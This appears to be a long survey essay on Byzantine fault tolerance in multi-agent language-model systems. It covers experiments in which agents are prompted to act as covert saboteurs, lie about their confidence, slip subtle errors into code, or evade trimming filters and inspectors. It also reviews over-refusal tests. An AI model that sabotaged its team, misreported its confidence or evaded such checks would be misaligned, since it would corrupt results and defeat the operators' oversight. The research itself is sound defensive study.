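*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes an army camped around an enemy city. Its generals communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan, but some of them may be traitors. The paper reduces this to a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

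The messages are unsigned, so a traitor can misreport what somebody else said. But every message arrives unaltered, the recipient knows who sent it, and everybody notices when a message is missing.

With a commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor makes the problem unsolvable. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, while Lieutenant 2 reports an order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 can explain this in two ways:

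- Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and is lying. The commander is loyal, so Lieutenant 1 must attack.
- The commander is a traitor and gave the two lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 2 is loyal and telling the truth.

Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages whether the traitor is the commander or Lieutenant 2, so Lieutenant 1 must attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey an order to retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. A traitorous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things by sending them different orders.

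A fourth member solves the problem. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, and each lieutenant tells the other two which order it received. Each then follows the majority of its three versions, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true versions and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants have the same three versions, so they make the same choice.

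A group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* traitors. For example, if six generals could cope with two traitors, then three generals could cope with one by each playing the parts of two of the six, but three generals cannot cope with a traitor. In a later note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport credits Shostak with the original method for four members and Pease with generalising it.

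Signatures remove the limit, because a traitor can no longer misquote anyone. If the commander signs two contradictory orders, the lieutenants can compare them and see the contradiction. AI agents can easily sign their messages in software, but this solution works only if every agent can tell a missing message from a late one.

### Crashed agents and slow ones

A group needs only 2*f* + 1 members to reach agreement if up to *f* of them may crash but none send false messages. In most networks, a member that hasn't answered may have crashed or may just be slow, so a group of *n* members can't wait for more than *n* − *f* answers, because the rest may never come. Two decisions, each backed by *n* − *f* members, could contradict each other unless at least one member took part in both. Any two such sets are guaranteed to share only *n* − 2*f* members, so *n* must be at least 2*f* + 1 to guarantee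 that they share one.

If members can also lie, one shared member isn't enough, because that member might be a liar. The overlap must then contain more than *f* members, which again requires 3*f* + 1 agents, with or without signatures. Five agents can therefore tolerate two crashes but only one liar.

Slow agents seriously complicate agreement among language models. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, ran three models side by side on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. In an average round the fastest model took 5.8 seconds and the slowest 370.6, so a system with a one-minute timeout would have treated working models as failed.

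The Aegean protocol handles only crashes. A leader sends out the task, waits for answers from a majority of the agents, circulates those answers and collects revised ones. If the leader crashes, the other agents elect a new one, which first requests the latest set of answers from a majority. Because any two majorities overlap, the new leader always receives any answers on which the old one had already based a decision.

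Language models also change their answers, unlike members of a classical protocol. In one of Ruan and colleagues' examples, two of three agents first answer 17. After reading one another's reasoning, two of the three answer 13, which is correct. Aegean can therefore require enough agents to give the same answer for several rounds in a row before accepting it.

Ruan and colleagues prove that accepted answers never get worse over time, as long as an agent that reads several answers always produces one at least as good as the best of them. Their own test suggests that agents don't always meet this condition. DeepSeek-R1 solved 70% of the AIME problems. Llama 3.1-8B, a weaker model, went from 3% to 54.4% after reading DeepSeek-R1's work, still well short of the 70% that the condition implies.

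### A game in which any number will do

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether language models can agree on a number when they have no reason to disagree. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent broadcasts a number and a short justification, reads a summary of what the others sent, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agreement is valid if all honest agents then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

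The agents were copies of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two small open models. Berdoz and colleagues first ran 600 games with no faulty agents.

| Games without faulty agents | Share ending in valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All games | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt doesn't mention faulty agents as a possibility | 75.4% |
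| Qwen3-14B, prompt warns that faulty agents may exist | 59.1% |

These are poor results for such an easy task. If every agent adopted the lowest number anyone proposed, they would always agree after one round. The agents had no shared rule like this and had to work one out in conversation, which got harder as the group grew.

The warning to be on guard lowered the success rate by 16 percentage points and roughly doubled the time to agreement, even though no agents were faulty. This is awkward for developers, because such a warning is an obvious way to try to make a team more robust.

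Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four faulty agents to eight honest copies of Qwen3-14B. Even one faulty agent sharply reduced the number of valid agreements. Most of the failed games ran out of time, and few ended on an invalid result.

The theorem doesn't explain these failures. Groups of 9, 10 and 11 with one, two and three faulty agents all satisfy the 3*f* + 1 requirement, and only the group of 12 with four faulty agents falls short. The faulty agents also had to send everyone the same message, so they couldn't do what the traitorous commander does. Since all honest agents received the same list of numbers, they could have agreed at once by each taking the middle one. (That number would lie within the range of the honest proposals, though it might not be one of them.)

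The design of the game also made stalls likely. The prompt told faulty agents that they would win if the deadline passed without agreement, and it recommended voting to continue. The two-thirds threshold counts every agent, so with three or four faulty agents, stopping takes eight votes, as many as there are honest agents. If the faulty agents vote to continue, a single honest agent who does the same keeps the game going. The honest agents' instructions also said that winning required all agents to propose the same value, which one faulty agent could prevent indefinitely. However, a separate prompt for the vote said that faulty agents might never agree and that this was fine.

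The experiment therefore shows that these models are bad at agreeing, but it is weaker evidence that faulty agents usually cause stalls rather than bad decisions. Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one adversarial strategy and two models from one family. The best models now available are far stronger and may well do better.

### Removing the highest and lowest values

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tried a similar game with an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, and 15 honest agents. The agents did not vote on when to stop, and a run succeeded if all honest agents held the same number at the end. Without help, the agents again failed well inside the theoretical limit. With six faulty agents among 21, the honest agents never agreed in ten attempts, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

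Anand and Pappas then placed a filter between the agents. The filter is an old method from distributed computing and needs only a few lines of ordinary code. Before an agent reads the others' numbers, the filter sorts them and removes the *f* highest and the *f* lowest. With *f* set to six, the agents agreed in every run.

| Faulty agents, with 15 honest ones | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
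|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. The filter helped even when every agent was honest, because the numbers left after trimming are close together. It also worked when *f* was larger than the true number of faulty agents, which is useful because operators rarely know that number exactly.

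The faulty agents' values were easy to filter out because their prompts told them to act as partly hidden saboteurs and pull the group towards the top or bottom of the range, where the filter removes values. The prompts also didn't mention the filter. Anand and Pappas warn that an agent proposing numbers inside the honest range could evade it. The method also requires values that software can sort, so it can't be applied directly to plans or written answers.

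### When failing to decide is dangerous

A group that stalls but never settles on a bad value is fail-safe in Arora and Kulkarni's terms, because it keeps safety but loses liveness. The games with faulty agents look roughly like this, but nothing in the agents' design guarantees it. Berdoz and colleagues ran 25 games per setting, so even a setting with no invalid results is compatible with a true invalid-result rate of up to about 13%.

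Whether a stall does harm depends on what happens in the meantime. If several agents must agree before a payment goes out, a stall leaves the money where it is. If they must agree to revoke the access of an agent that is deleting files, the deletions continue until they agree, so a saboteur can do harm just by prolonging the discussion.

In "The Byzantine Generals Problem" by Lamport and colleagues, a traitorous commander might send no order, so the generals have a default set in advance, which is to retreat. A team of agents also needs a default, and for a vote on an emergency stop it should probably be to stop when the deadline passes.

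Suppose that *f* of *n* agents may be faulty and that an action takes *k* votes. The faulty agents alone can't trigger the action if *k* is greater than *f*, and can't block it if *k* is at most *n* − *f*. With 12 agents, four of them faulty, *k* can be anything from five to eight. The game's two-thirds rule requires eight, which suits an irreversible action such as deleting an archive. Five would be better for an emergency stop, because the stop would still work if three of the eight honest agents were slow or mistaken.

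*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method for making generated output safer by combining several models. By design, the method can return no output. The designer assumes that at least *s* of the *k* models are safe, but does not need to know which.

1. The algorithm picks a model at random and has it generate a candidate, such as a picture or a piece of code.
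2. It computes how probable that candidate was under each of the *k* models.
3. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest figures divided by the average of all *k*.
4. If it has rejected *R* candidates in a row, it returns nothing.

With three models, two of them safe, the algorithm always accepts a candidate that is equally probable under all three. If the faulty model would produce the candidate 90% of the time and each safe model 0.1% of the time, the algorithm accepts it about once in 300 tries. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any definition of "unsafe", the chance of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. A larger *R* means fewer refusals but a weaker guarantee.

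They tested the algorithm on 30 picture prompts, with one of three sources hiding a fictitious credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would leak the number a third of the time. The algorithm never leaked it. It returned nothing for 37% of prompts with *R* at 1, 10% with *R* at 3 and none with *R* at 4. The test was deliberately easy, and with only 30 prompts the true leak rate could be as high as 12%. The method may be impractical for long texts, because even two safe models rarely assign similar probabilities to the same long text, so it would refuse almost everything. It also gives no protection if all the models share a flaw.

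### Six faulty agents out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of language-model agents can tolerate six faulty members out of seven (85.7%), although the theorem allows only two.

Zheng and colleagues use the term "Byzantine agents" for weaker models that are trying to answer correctly. In their first experiment, the honest agent was GPT-4o-mini and the other six were GPT-3.5-turbo. The agents answered ten school mathematics problems, which the researchers chose because strong models tend to get them right and weak ones tend to get them wrong. When all the agents could read each other's answers, the share of correct agents rose from 63% to 81%.

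The starting accuracy of 63% means that 44 of the 70 initial answers were correct. The honest agent gave at most ten of those, so the six supposedly faulty agents got at least 34 of their 60 answers right. Because most answers were correct from the start, the group did not have six faulty members in any ordinary sense.

In a harder second experiment, one Llama 3.1 model got all ten problems right, while six copies of the older Llama 3 got all ten wrong. A small classifier used each model's internal activations to estimate how likely its answer was to be correct. Agents adopted answers from neighbours with higher confidence, and the group then chose the answer with the highest average confidence. When every agent was connected to every other, all seven ended up with the right answer.

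This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the task is different. Lieutenant 1 can't work out by reasoning whether the commander said "attack", since either order would be plausible. An agent with a mathematics problem can solve it independently or check another agent's solution step by step, so one agent with the correct answer can persuade a wrong majority. The weaker models also followed the protocol and changed their answers when shown a better one, whereas a true Byzantine agent could ignore the evidence and lie about its confidence.

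Zheng and colleagues also used questions from XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game. Here the agents stated their confidence in words. The share of correct agents rose only from 26% to 30% when all the agents were connected to each other, and it fell from 20% to 9% in a tree-shaped network. These questions are the study's closest test of safety, but they measure needless refusals more than harm.

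### Scoring other agents' answers

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested Zheng and colleagues' method with a faulty agent that sent wrong answers and always falsely reported a confidence of 1.0. They compared that method with their own, in which no agent relies on what another reports about itself.

Each agent first solves the problem. It then reads its neighbours' answers and, after working through the problem again, scores each between 0 and 1. It discards up to *F* of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. The agents repeat this for six rounds.

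Discarding messages can cut a network into pieces, so Lee and colleagues also specify which agents should be connected. They require the network to be *r*-robust, which means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least *r* neighbours outside it. If *r* is *F* + 1, that agent still has an outside source after discarding *F* messages, so the network can't split into groups that read only their own members' answers. A fully connected group of seven has an *r* of 4, so each agent can discard three messages. Lee and colleagues also tried networks that are equally robust with fewer connections, which gives the agents fewer messages to read.

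The results below are for fully connected groups of seven agents. Four agents in each group were strong and honest. The other three were one liar and two weak honest agents in the first two tests, and three liars in the last.

| Test | Method | Strong agents' accuracy, before and after discussion | Majority of honest agents correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | Zheng and colleagues | 81% → 50% | 49% |
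| MATH, 100 problems | Lee and colleagues | 81% → 78% | 78% |
| AIME 2025 | Zheng and colleagues | 78% → 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | Lee and colleagues | 74% → 67% | 77% |
| HMMT-25 | Zheng and colleagues | 100% → 10% | 10% |
| HMMT-25 | Lee and colleagues | 100% → 93% | 93% |

On AIME, one lying agent among seven reduced the older method's accuracy to zero. In the test on HMMT, another mathematics competition, the strong agents were copies of GPT-5.6-sol, a far more capable model than those in the earlier experiments. Their greater capability did not protect them from a rule that favors whichever agent reports the most confidence.

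Lee and colleagues' method limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. In all three tests, the strong agents would have done better by ignoring the others. The weak agents gained from the discussion, improving from 67% to 72% on AIME. A group of seven agents needs 91 model calls per question, compared with seven if each agent answers once.

The faulty agents were also fairly easy to detect because they replayed a weak model's answers to unrelated questions. A plausible wrong solution would be harder to score. Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and discard them. They prove that the surviving answers score at least as well as the worst answer from a reliable agent, but the accuracy of those scores depends on the model that assigns them.

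### Coordinating without a leader

Many agreement protocols have a leader that proposes an answer for the others to vote on. Each faulty leader can waste a whole round, and a mediocre proposal may win even though another agent has a better one. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system with no leader. Worker agents answer the question in parallel, and a separate group of evaluator agents scores every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, including factual errors and faulty logic. The evaluators exchange their scores, combine them by a fixed rule and select the answer with the highest combined score.

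The rule is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. Like an ordinary median, it moves little when a few scores are extreme, whereas an average can move a lot. Suppose that eight honest evaluators each score the better of two answers 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, for a total lead of 80 points. One faulty evaluator that gives the better answer 0 and the worse one 100 would give the worse answer the higher average. For this reason, *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) also uses robust rules to combine evaluators' scores.

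Jo and Park tested the rule on one question by adding faulty evaluators to a group of eight honest ones. The faulty evaluators gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to all others. The system chose a correct answer with up to six faulty evaluators but chose the bad answer with seven, even though the honest evaluators still outnumbered them. The geometric median keeps a minority from moving the result arbitrarily far, but it doesn't guarantee that the ranking stays correct.

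In this example, the geometric median was barely better than a plain average. The honest evaluators gave the best answer 710 points in total and the bad one 181. Since each faulty evaluator adds 100 points to the bad answer, an average would have chosen correctly with up to five of them. The bad answer contained inserted advertisements and altered numbers, so honest evaluators gave it low scores, and almost any rule would have chosen correctly with a few faulty evaluators. The geometric median should help more when the bad answer is nearly as convincing as the good one.

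On 100 difficult exam questions, the system got 71 right, compared with 64 for a leader whose proposal needs two-thirds of the votes and 50 for one whose proposal needs a simple majority. Jo and Park didn't run those two alternatives in full but assumed that the leader would always propose roughly the worst answer that could still pass, which biases the comparison against leaders. The system's speed advantage is easier to accept. It took about 221 seconds to reach a decision however many agents were faulty, while leader-based protocols took longer with each consecutive faulty leader.

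The evaluators also made mistakes without sabotage. In Jo and Park's worked example, an honest worker's wrong answer scored 83.0, higher than a correct answer, which scored 80.4. No way of combining scores can correct an error that most evaluators share.

Robust rules have a further weakness when agents have different information. Engineers developed many of them for training a model on several machines, where an honest machine's result should resemble the others'. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) points out that an honest specialist in a team of agents may be the outlier because it has seen something the others haven't. If only one of five reviewers has opened the file showing that a refund would go to a stranger's account, it will score the refund far lower than the other four do, and a median will treat that score much as it would a saboteur's.

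## Faulty workers and faulty coordinators in language-model teams

In most teams of language models, each agent has a job, such as planning, writing code or reviewing it, and the work passes from one agent to the next rather than being settled by a vote. The damage a faulty agent does therefore depends partly on its position. Researchers have tested faulty workers fairly thoroughly and faulty coordinators much less. Almost all of them measured whether the team produced a correct answer, not whether it did harm.

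### One faulty worker in six teams

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the first systematic comparison in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They compared six existing systems, two for each of three team structures. In a linear team, each agent hands its output to the next and gets no reply. In a flat team, all the agents talk to one another. In a hierarchical team, some of the agents talk to one another, and another agent above them directs the work or picks the result.

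| Structure | System | Agents | Faulty worker | Agent that gives the final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MetaGPT | 5 | Code engineer | Test engineer |
| Linear | Self-collaboration | 3 | Coder | Tester |
| Flat | Camel | 2 | Assistant | User |
| Flat | SPP | 2 to 5 | Programmer | AI assistant |
| Hierarchical | MAD | 3 | Debater | Judge |
| Hierarchical | AgentVerse | 4 | Solver | Critic |

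Camel's "User" is also a language model, which gives the Assistant its instructions one at a time.

The teams wrote short Python programs, answered arithmetic questions with hidden traps, translated ambiguous sentences and judged which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the systems only write code. The teams ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now several generations old.

Huang and colleagues introduced faults in two ways. Their AutoTransform method uses a language model to rewrite one agent's instructions so that the agent still does its job but makes errors that are hard to spot. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and corrupts its outgoing messages, by default a fifth of the lines in each one. The other agents got no warning in either case.

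These are the average scores, out of 100, across the four tasks:

| Structure | GPT-3.5, no fault | Rewritten instructions | Corrupted messages | GPT-4o, no fault | Rewritten instructions | Corrupted messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 55.6 | 38.2 | 38.3 | 67.2 | 30.1 | 44.1 |
| Flat | 54.4 | 43.9 | 40.3 | 67.5 | 56.9 | 60.5 |
| Hierarchical | 53.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 67.8 | 60.8 | 64.0 |

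Hierarchical teams lost an average of 5.5 points across both models and both kinds of fault, compared with 10.5 for flat teams and 23.7 for linear teams. The average loss was largest on code, at 22.6 points, and smallest on translation, at 4.7.

Rewriting one agent's instructions lowered the score of linear GPT-4o teams from 67 to 30, the worst result in the table and below that of GPT-3.5 teams with the same fault. Huang and colleagues explain that faulty GPT-3.5 agents tended to lose track of the instruction to make errors once other agents asked them for corrections, while GPT-4o agents kept following it. A more capable model is also better at sabotaging its team, so newer models do not necessarily make such teams more robust. In a follow-up with Llama 3.1 70B, rewritten instructions lowered scores by 9 points in hierarchical teams, 38 in flat teams and 62 in linear teams.

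The reason the hierarchical teams did better is less clear. On the coding task with corrupted messages, the hierarchical AgentVerse lost 23.2 points, as many as the linear MetaGPT. MAD, the other hierarchical system, lost only 8.5. MAD has two debaters working on the same question, so its judge usually has a sound answer to compare with the faulty one. Huang and colleagues give much the same explanation for hierarchical teams in general. If it is right, having a second worker on the same question may matter as much as the hierarchy.

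A cleaner comparison used four agents in both teams and changed only the connections between them. On 50 arithmetic questions, a team with a leader fell from 18 correct answers to 15 or 14, depending on the kind of fault. A team in which everyone talked to everyone fell from 14 to 10 or 8. The team with a leader again lost fewer correct answers, but the difference was only one or two.

The kind of error made a large difference in Self-collaboration, a linear system that runs its code through a compiler. It scored 76.2 without faults, 75.6 with injected syntax errors and 40.9 with injected logic errors. For syntax errors, the compiler is close to a true detector in Arora and Kulkarni's sense, and other agents' claims about the code don't affect its result. Language-model reviewers are easier to mislead. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, agents from all six systems accepted broken code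 after someone added a comment claiming the bug was fixed.

Injecting an error sometimes helped, because it prompted a review that also found a mistake that was already there. MAD, for instance, improved by up to 12% at judging chatbot answers.

### Faults above the workers

In all of these main runs, the faulty agent was a worker, and the judge or critic above it worked correctly. The 5.5-point loss therefore doesn't show what happens when the supervisor is faulty, which is the more important question for safety.

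Huang and colleagues compared faulty workers with faulty coordinators in a smaller test on the coding task. Camel scored 62.2 without faults, 29.3 with a faulty Assistant and 25.3 with a faulty User. MetaGPT scored 50.0 without faults, 26.8 with a faulty coder and 22.0 with a faulty product manager, which assigns work to the coder. They conclude that agents that assign tasks matter more than agents that carry them out.

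The evidence for this is thin. The extra loss is only seven or eight problems out of 164, and Huang and colleagues classify neither Camel nor MetaGPT as a hierarchical team. They describe the comparison as a test of rewritten instructions, but both worker scores match the ones they list elsewhere for corrupted messages, so it may have mixed the two methods.

Huang and colleagues got a clearer result from a test on AgentVerse, which is hierarchical. The solver was always faulty, and they added a second faulty agent.

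| Faulty agents in AgentVerse | Correct out of 50, corrupted messages | Correct out of 50, rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 14 |
| Solver | 10 | 8 |
| Solver and critic | 7 | 7 |
| Solver and planner | 6 | 1 |

With corrupted messages, it hardly mattered whether the second faulty agent was the critic or the planner. With rewritten instructions, a faulty planner left the team with almost no correct answers, while a faulty critic made it miss only one more question. The theory of detectors and correctors suggested that losing a coordinator would mostly cause delay, provided that something sound still checked its assignments. AgentVerse's critic was sound in the planner tests but evidently couldn't make up for a bad plan, at least when the solver was faulty too. Nobody tested a faulty planner alone, so it is unknown whether a sound solver could have resisted one.

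### Challengers and inspectors

Huang and colleagues proposed two remedies. The Challenger is a paragraph added to every agent's instructions, telling the agent to question the messages it receives instead of only carrying out its own task. The Inspector is an additional agent that intercepts every message, checks it and corrects any errors it finds. These are the results for Self-collaboration on the coding task:

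| Fault | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Rewritten instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Corrupted messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The paper's best-known figure, a recovery of 96.4%, comes from the middle row. The fault lowered the team's score by 76.2 − 43.3 = 32.9 points, and the two remedies together restored 75.0 − 43.3 = 31.7 of them, or 96.4% of the loss. The same calculation for corrupted messages gives 93%. The 96.4% is a share of the lost score, although Huang and colleagues' abstract describes it as a share of errors.

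This is an impressive repair for a few extra instructions and one more agent, but the Inspector never failed in any of these runs. It also has more power than any worker because it can rewrite every message between agents. AutoInject has the same access, and using it to corrupt just one agent's messages lowered the team's score from 76.2 to 40.9. An Inspector that introduced errors could corrupt all the agents' messages at once. If it merely approved everything, the team's scores would presumably fall back towards those in the "no remedy" column, or to the Challenger's scores if the team also used the Challenger.

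The remedies also work only against the kind of fault they were built for. Lee, Kim and Woo (2026), in *MA-Mesh*, retested the combination with a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini, on the harder task of building applications with a graphical interface. They corrupted text and also terminated agents at random. Their system, MA-Mesh, gives every agent a proxy, a small supervising component that handles all the agent's messages. If an agent doesn't answer in time, or its work repeatedly fails review, the proxy has a separate "meta-agent" create a replacement.

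| Fault | Challenger and Inspector | MA-Mesh |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 75.3% |
| Corrupted outputs | 47.4% | 67.9% |
| Corrupted instructions | 19.3% | 65.3% |
| Terminated agents | 4.5% | 71.1% |
| All three | 1.6% | 65.7% |

The Challenger and Inspector worked moderately well against corrupted outputs, the fault closest to those Huang and colleagues had studied, but hardly at all against terminated agents. An inspector can correct a bad message, but it has nothing to correct if no message arrives. Two older systems with no dedicated repair mechanism did much better when agents were terminated, scoring 48.0% and 32.9%.

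MA-Mesh's proxies detected every terminated agent, because a timeout is enough to reveal one, but only 82% to 84% of the agents with corrupted outputs or instructions. Crashes are again easier to detect, even though they do the most damage to a team that isn't prepared for them.

Lee, Kim and Woo then removed parts of their system and tested it on web development under all three faults. The score fell from 49.8% to 17.6% without peer review, to 4.1% without replacement of agents, and to zero without the proxies. When there were no faults, the team without proxies still scored 46.1%, so an operator who tested it only under normal conditions might conclude that the proxies helped only modestly and could be removed. The researchers assume in their experiments that the proxies and the meta-agent never fail. Since agents can communicate only through their proxies, a failed proxy would presumably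 cut off a healthy agent.

### Where the factor of 17 comes from

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and MIT, reports that errors grow about 17 times among independent agents but only 4.4 times when a coordinator checks the work. Advocates of central coordination can cite these figures. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) wrongly credits them to Cemri and colleagues, who compiled a catalogue of multi-agent failures.

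Kim and colleagues compared 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, giving each the same total computing budget. In the independent teams, agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so nothing checked their work. In the centralised teams, an orchestrator assigned the work over several rounds and checked the results before combining them. In a third kind of team, the agents had no leader and debated instead.

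| | Single agent | Independent agents | Central orchestrator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Error amplification" | 1.0 | 17.2 | 4.4 | 7.8 |
| Share of tasks failed | 53.4% | 63.0% | 53.7% | 52.3% |

Kim and colleagues define the amplification figure as the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, which they estimated from the text in the agents' logs. The 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates, because 17 times 53.4% is more than 900%. Independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, and teams with an orchestrator failed about as often as a single agent. The definition is also hard to reconcile with the results. Independent agents never communicate, and the paper's breakdown of errors lists no coordination failures for them, yet their teams have by far the highest amplification.

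Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of a team, such as its efficiency, amplification also had no statistically significant effect on success. Checking can still help. In the logs, central coordination cut the rate at which agents overlooked facts they had already established from a baseline of 16% to 25% to about 8%. But a designer shouldn't expect a coordinator to cut harmful mistakes by three-quarters, and the study didn't measure harm.

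Nor did Kim and colleagues break anything. The errors were the models' ordinary mistakes, and every orchestrator worked as well as its model allowed. A simple model in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), which cites the same two numbers, makes it possible to work out what a broken one would do. Suppose that each of *n* workers makes an error with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that the team fails if any error survives. If a coordinator catches a share *d* of the errors, the team fails with probability

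1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

With four workers that each err 5% of the time, the team fails 18.5% of the time if nobody checks their work and 4.9% of the time if the coordinator catches three-quarters of the errors (*d* = 0.75). If the coordinator crashes, the team produces no answer. If it keeps combining results but stops checking them (*d* = 0), the failure rate returns to 18.5%. This calculation excludes any errors the coordinator adds.

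In this model, a team fails at most *n* times as often as one worker. The main experiments had teams of up to four agents, so amplification in this sense could not have exceeded 4, far below 17.

### Coordinators that fail without sabotage

Coordinators often fail even when no one has sabotaged them. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) attributes most task failures in the systems it examined to the orchestrator, and only 32.4% to individual workers. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in records of agent debates. Of 1,702 records with a coordination failure, 1,379 involved a problem at the moderator or hierarchy level. In 219 of them, the last step chose or produced a wrong answer even though the agents' messages contained a better basis for an answer.

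Some of these failures are obvious. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies 22% of the problems it collected as orchestration and execution failures. In one of them, a chain of agents stopped after the first agent, which a user would notice quickly. Other failures are silent. *OrchestraBench* (2026) points out that a coordinator that sends a task to the wrong specialist usually still gets a plausible answer back. In the refund system, a coordinator might send a fraud question to the agent that writes replies, which would return a polite, well-written reply even though no agent had investigated the question.

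The coordinator may not always need the strongest model. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in centralised teams on a web-research benchmark, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one in all three model families. A weak coordinator may still give assignments that good workers can use. Huang and colleagues studied a different problem, a faulty planner that actively misled its team.

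### A coordinator that the workers can't see

Workers might be able to question a bad coordinator, but only if they can discover that there is one. Many commercial systems hide the coordinator from both the other agents and the customer. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) tested whether hiding the coordinator changes how agents behave, using 365 runs with teams of five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

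Some teams had a known leader, which shared summaries under its own name. In others, the same agent secretly edited and redistributed messages, and the workers received its changes as an announcement that team policy had been updated. The remaining teams had five equal members. Some teams of each type also received a long list of ethical rules.

In one task, the agents role-played residents of a facility whose automated management made increasingly abusive demands. It ordered them to make political statements, to disclose sexual information, and finally to choose someone to expel into the freezing cold. In the other task, the agents reviewed a software specification with three planted flaws, including a serious security hole.

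Fukui's evidence on protective behaviour is a count of protective keywords during the role-play. The counts below are for ordinary members of teams with the ethical rules.

| | Hidden orchestrator | Visible leader | No leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective keywords per agent | 24.0 | 26.1 | 30.7 |
| Words spoken in public per agent | 1,143 | 1,238 | 1,336 |
| Keywords per 1,000 public words | 21.0 | 21.1 | 23.0 |

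Agents under a hidden orchestrator used the fewest protective words, but they also spoke the least. Relative to how much they said, hiding the orchestrator made almost no difference, and having one at all made only a small difference. These results only weakly support the claim in the paper's title. The study's main index of "dissociation" also rises when protective words become more frequent, which seems inconsistent with treating their loss as the danger.

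The difference in where the agents wrote was much larger. Each agent could speak publicly, whisper to another agent or write private notes. Private notes made up 44% of the hidden orchestrator's actions, compared with 22% of the visible leader's. Fukui interprets this as a withdrawal into private thought, by analogy with human psychology. Much of it has a simpler explanation. The hidden orchestrator was told that the other members couldn't directly see its statements, so it had little reason to make any. That doesn't explain why its workers also wrote more private notes than workers under a visible leader (11% of their actions, compared with 5%).

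None of this showed up in the software review. All 125 teams that received the flawed specification found at least one planted flaw, and nearly all found all three, whatever their structure. Fukui concludes that tests of outward behaviour can miss a serious change inside a team. That may be true, but the review was so easy for this model that it couldn't reveal any difference between teams. The scoring was also lenient. It searched for keywords and found some, though fewer, in all 60 reviews of a specification with no planted flaws. And because the role-play and the review were separate tasks, as Fukui acknowledges, the results can't establish that a team performed perfectly on the same task that disturbed it.

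A weaker model, Llama 3.3 70B, did fail the review outright, and an ordinary test of output would have caught the failure. In three small pilot rounds, the share of teams that found at least one flaw fell from 89% to 62% to 11%.

The orchestrator in these experiments was hidden but not faulty, so the experiments don't show what a hidden and faulty one would do. Its faults would probably be hard to detect, because workers that mistake a coordinator's edits for official policy have no reason to challenge them and may not detect a crash.

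### Crashing agents in the middle of a task

In *PANDA*, Laws and Nita-Rotaru (2026) tested four systems on questions that required facts from two Wikipedia pages, and made at least one agent crash during every task. Each system had ten workers running on GPT-5.4-mini. Three systems completed none of the tasks: Magentic-One, which has a central orchestrator; AgentNet, which passes work along a chain; and Internet of Agents, which arranges its agents in a tree. Their own system, PANDA, completed all of them by detecting the crashed agent and giving its part of the plan to another agent with the same skills. The version of PANDA with a central orchestrator scored 72.3 on a measure of how closely answers match the correct ones, slightly below its score of 74.1 without crashes.

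The three older systems failed by stopping, so they lost liveness but didn't give wrong answers. The effect was different when Laws and Nita-Rotaru introduced a silent fault, making one agent return an irrelevant search result every time while it otherwise seemed to work normally.

| System | Score without faults | Score with one silently faulty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 48.5 | 52.3 |
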